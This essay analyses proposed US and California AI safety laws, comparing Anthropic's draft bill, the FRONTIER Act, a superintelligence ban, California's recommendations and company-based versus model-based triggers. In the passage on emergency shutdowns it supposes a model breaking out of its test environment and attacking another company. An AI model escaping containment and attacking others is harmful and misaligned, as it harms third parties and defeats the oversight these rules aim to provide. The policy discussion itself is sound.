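Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July. Both require outside evaluators, but Anthropic's draft sets no standards or licensing for them. Under the draft, the court would give no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model would cause the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

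There is a reasonable case for involving a court. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, it gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). A judge would protect developers from arbitrary orders like that, but a full hearing could come too late if a model's weights were about to be released online. A law could allow a short emergency order when a model fails a hazard test and require a hearing within days.

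Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft translated the June framework into legislative language and left out some things the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the bill still showed which terms Anthropic would accept. The company has since promised to revise the wording that would override state laws.

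Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published five principles for AI legislation on 30 November, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). A week later he listed them in a post reproduced in Chinese by 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). They include mandatory testing, evaluators with access similar to employees', a waiting period to slow AI systems' improvement of their successors, and delaying releases for safety reasons. A waiting period has a practical advantage over most legal consequences because it needs no capability score if it starts whenever one model begins helping to build the next, though someone has to define how much help counts.

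The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. TechSpot reports that developers who break its rules could face 20 years in prison.

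Including precursors makes sense for a ban, since a trigger that waited for superintelligence might apply too late. But false positives are very serious when the consequence is prison, which is the complaint in Reason's headline. A trait worded as "can carry out AI research", for instance, might already describe models on sale. The developer also has to be able to test for the trait during training, or the law would punish people for something they could discover only after breaking it. Reason reports that in November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

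According to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), California's November recommendations say the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Under the recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

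Baseline standards that apply to everyone need no trigger, which removes the problem of models just below a threshold. They would have to be light, though, because a strict requirement such as outside testing during training would also apply to a company selling spam filters. An emergency shutdown can be triggered by an incident instead of a benchmark score. If a model has broken out of its test environment and attacked another company, the incident is enough evidence that it has that capability, but some harm may already have happened.

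What the proposed cap covers depends on how it defines recursive self-improvement. The governor's office describes this as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Under a literal reading, the cap would not apply to a company that let AI write all the code and run all the experiments, as long as people still chose some of the ideas. METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that progress can double under roughly those conditions. A cap based on the pace of progress would apply earlier, but regulators would find that pace harder to measure.

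### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a June 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, argues that the law should regulate large AI developers rather than individual models. It suggests a trigger based on a company's spending on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year. This figure is fairly easy to audit, doesn't change when a benchmark does, and exempts small companies. Regulating the company also covers activities that aren't tied to one model, such as internal use, security and research into new training methods.

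Events since then have strengthened parts of this argument. Rules for automated AI research, for instance, have to cover a company's internal work. Sexton points out that agent products such as OpenAI's Codex are systems built around models, so rules for models alone won't cover them. If the duties applied to the company itself, it would have to consider the whole product.

Some American proposals already combine triggers. *AI Worker Protection*, a proposed California ballot initiative, would cover companies that meet a scale test and either have their main frontier research site in the state or employ at least 100 people there on frontier AI. A new commission would regulate these companies, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026). The location condition is weak because a company with its main site elsewhere could avoid it by keeping its Californian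 frontier AI team below 100 people.

The main objection to company-based rules is that danger doesn't always come from large companies. A spending trigger would cover the leading generalist among the four invented systems, but probably not a university's sequence model or a small firm's cyber-tuned one. California's legislators acknowledged this problem in the opening findings of SB 53. If the training cost of an ability falls tenfold a year, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $10 million in two years, which companies below the trigger could easily afford.

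Existing laws combine the two approaches by requiring both a large model and a large company for the heaviest duties, so they can miss developers that meet only one condition. For example, SB 53's revenue condition can exclude a well-funded laboratory that has no product to sell. Anthropic's framework avoids this by counting research spending as an alternative to revenue. Ziosi and co-authors list the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

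Company-based duties would be more useful if they covered every model the company makes. Large developers have the staff and money to run hazard tests on their small distilled models as well as their leading ones, so the law could require them to do so. For everyone else, the law could use a short questionnaire followed by a hazard-specific trigger. A university with a dangerous sequence model would then have duties for that model, but not the company-wide duties of a developer like OpenAI.
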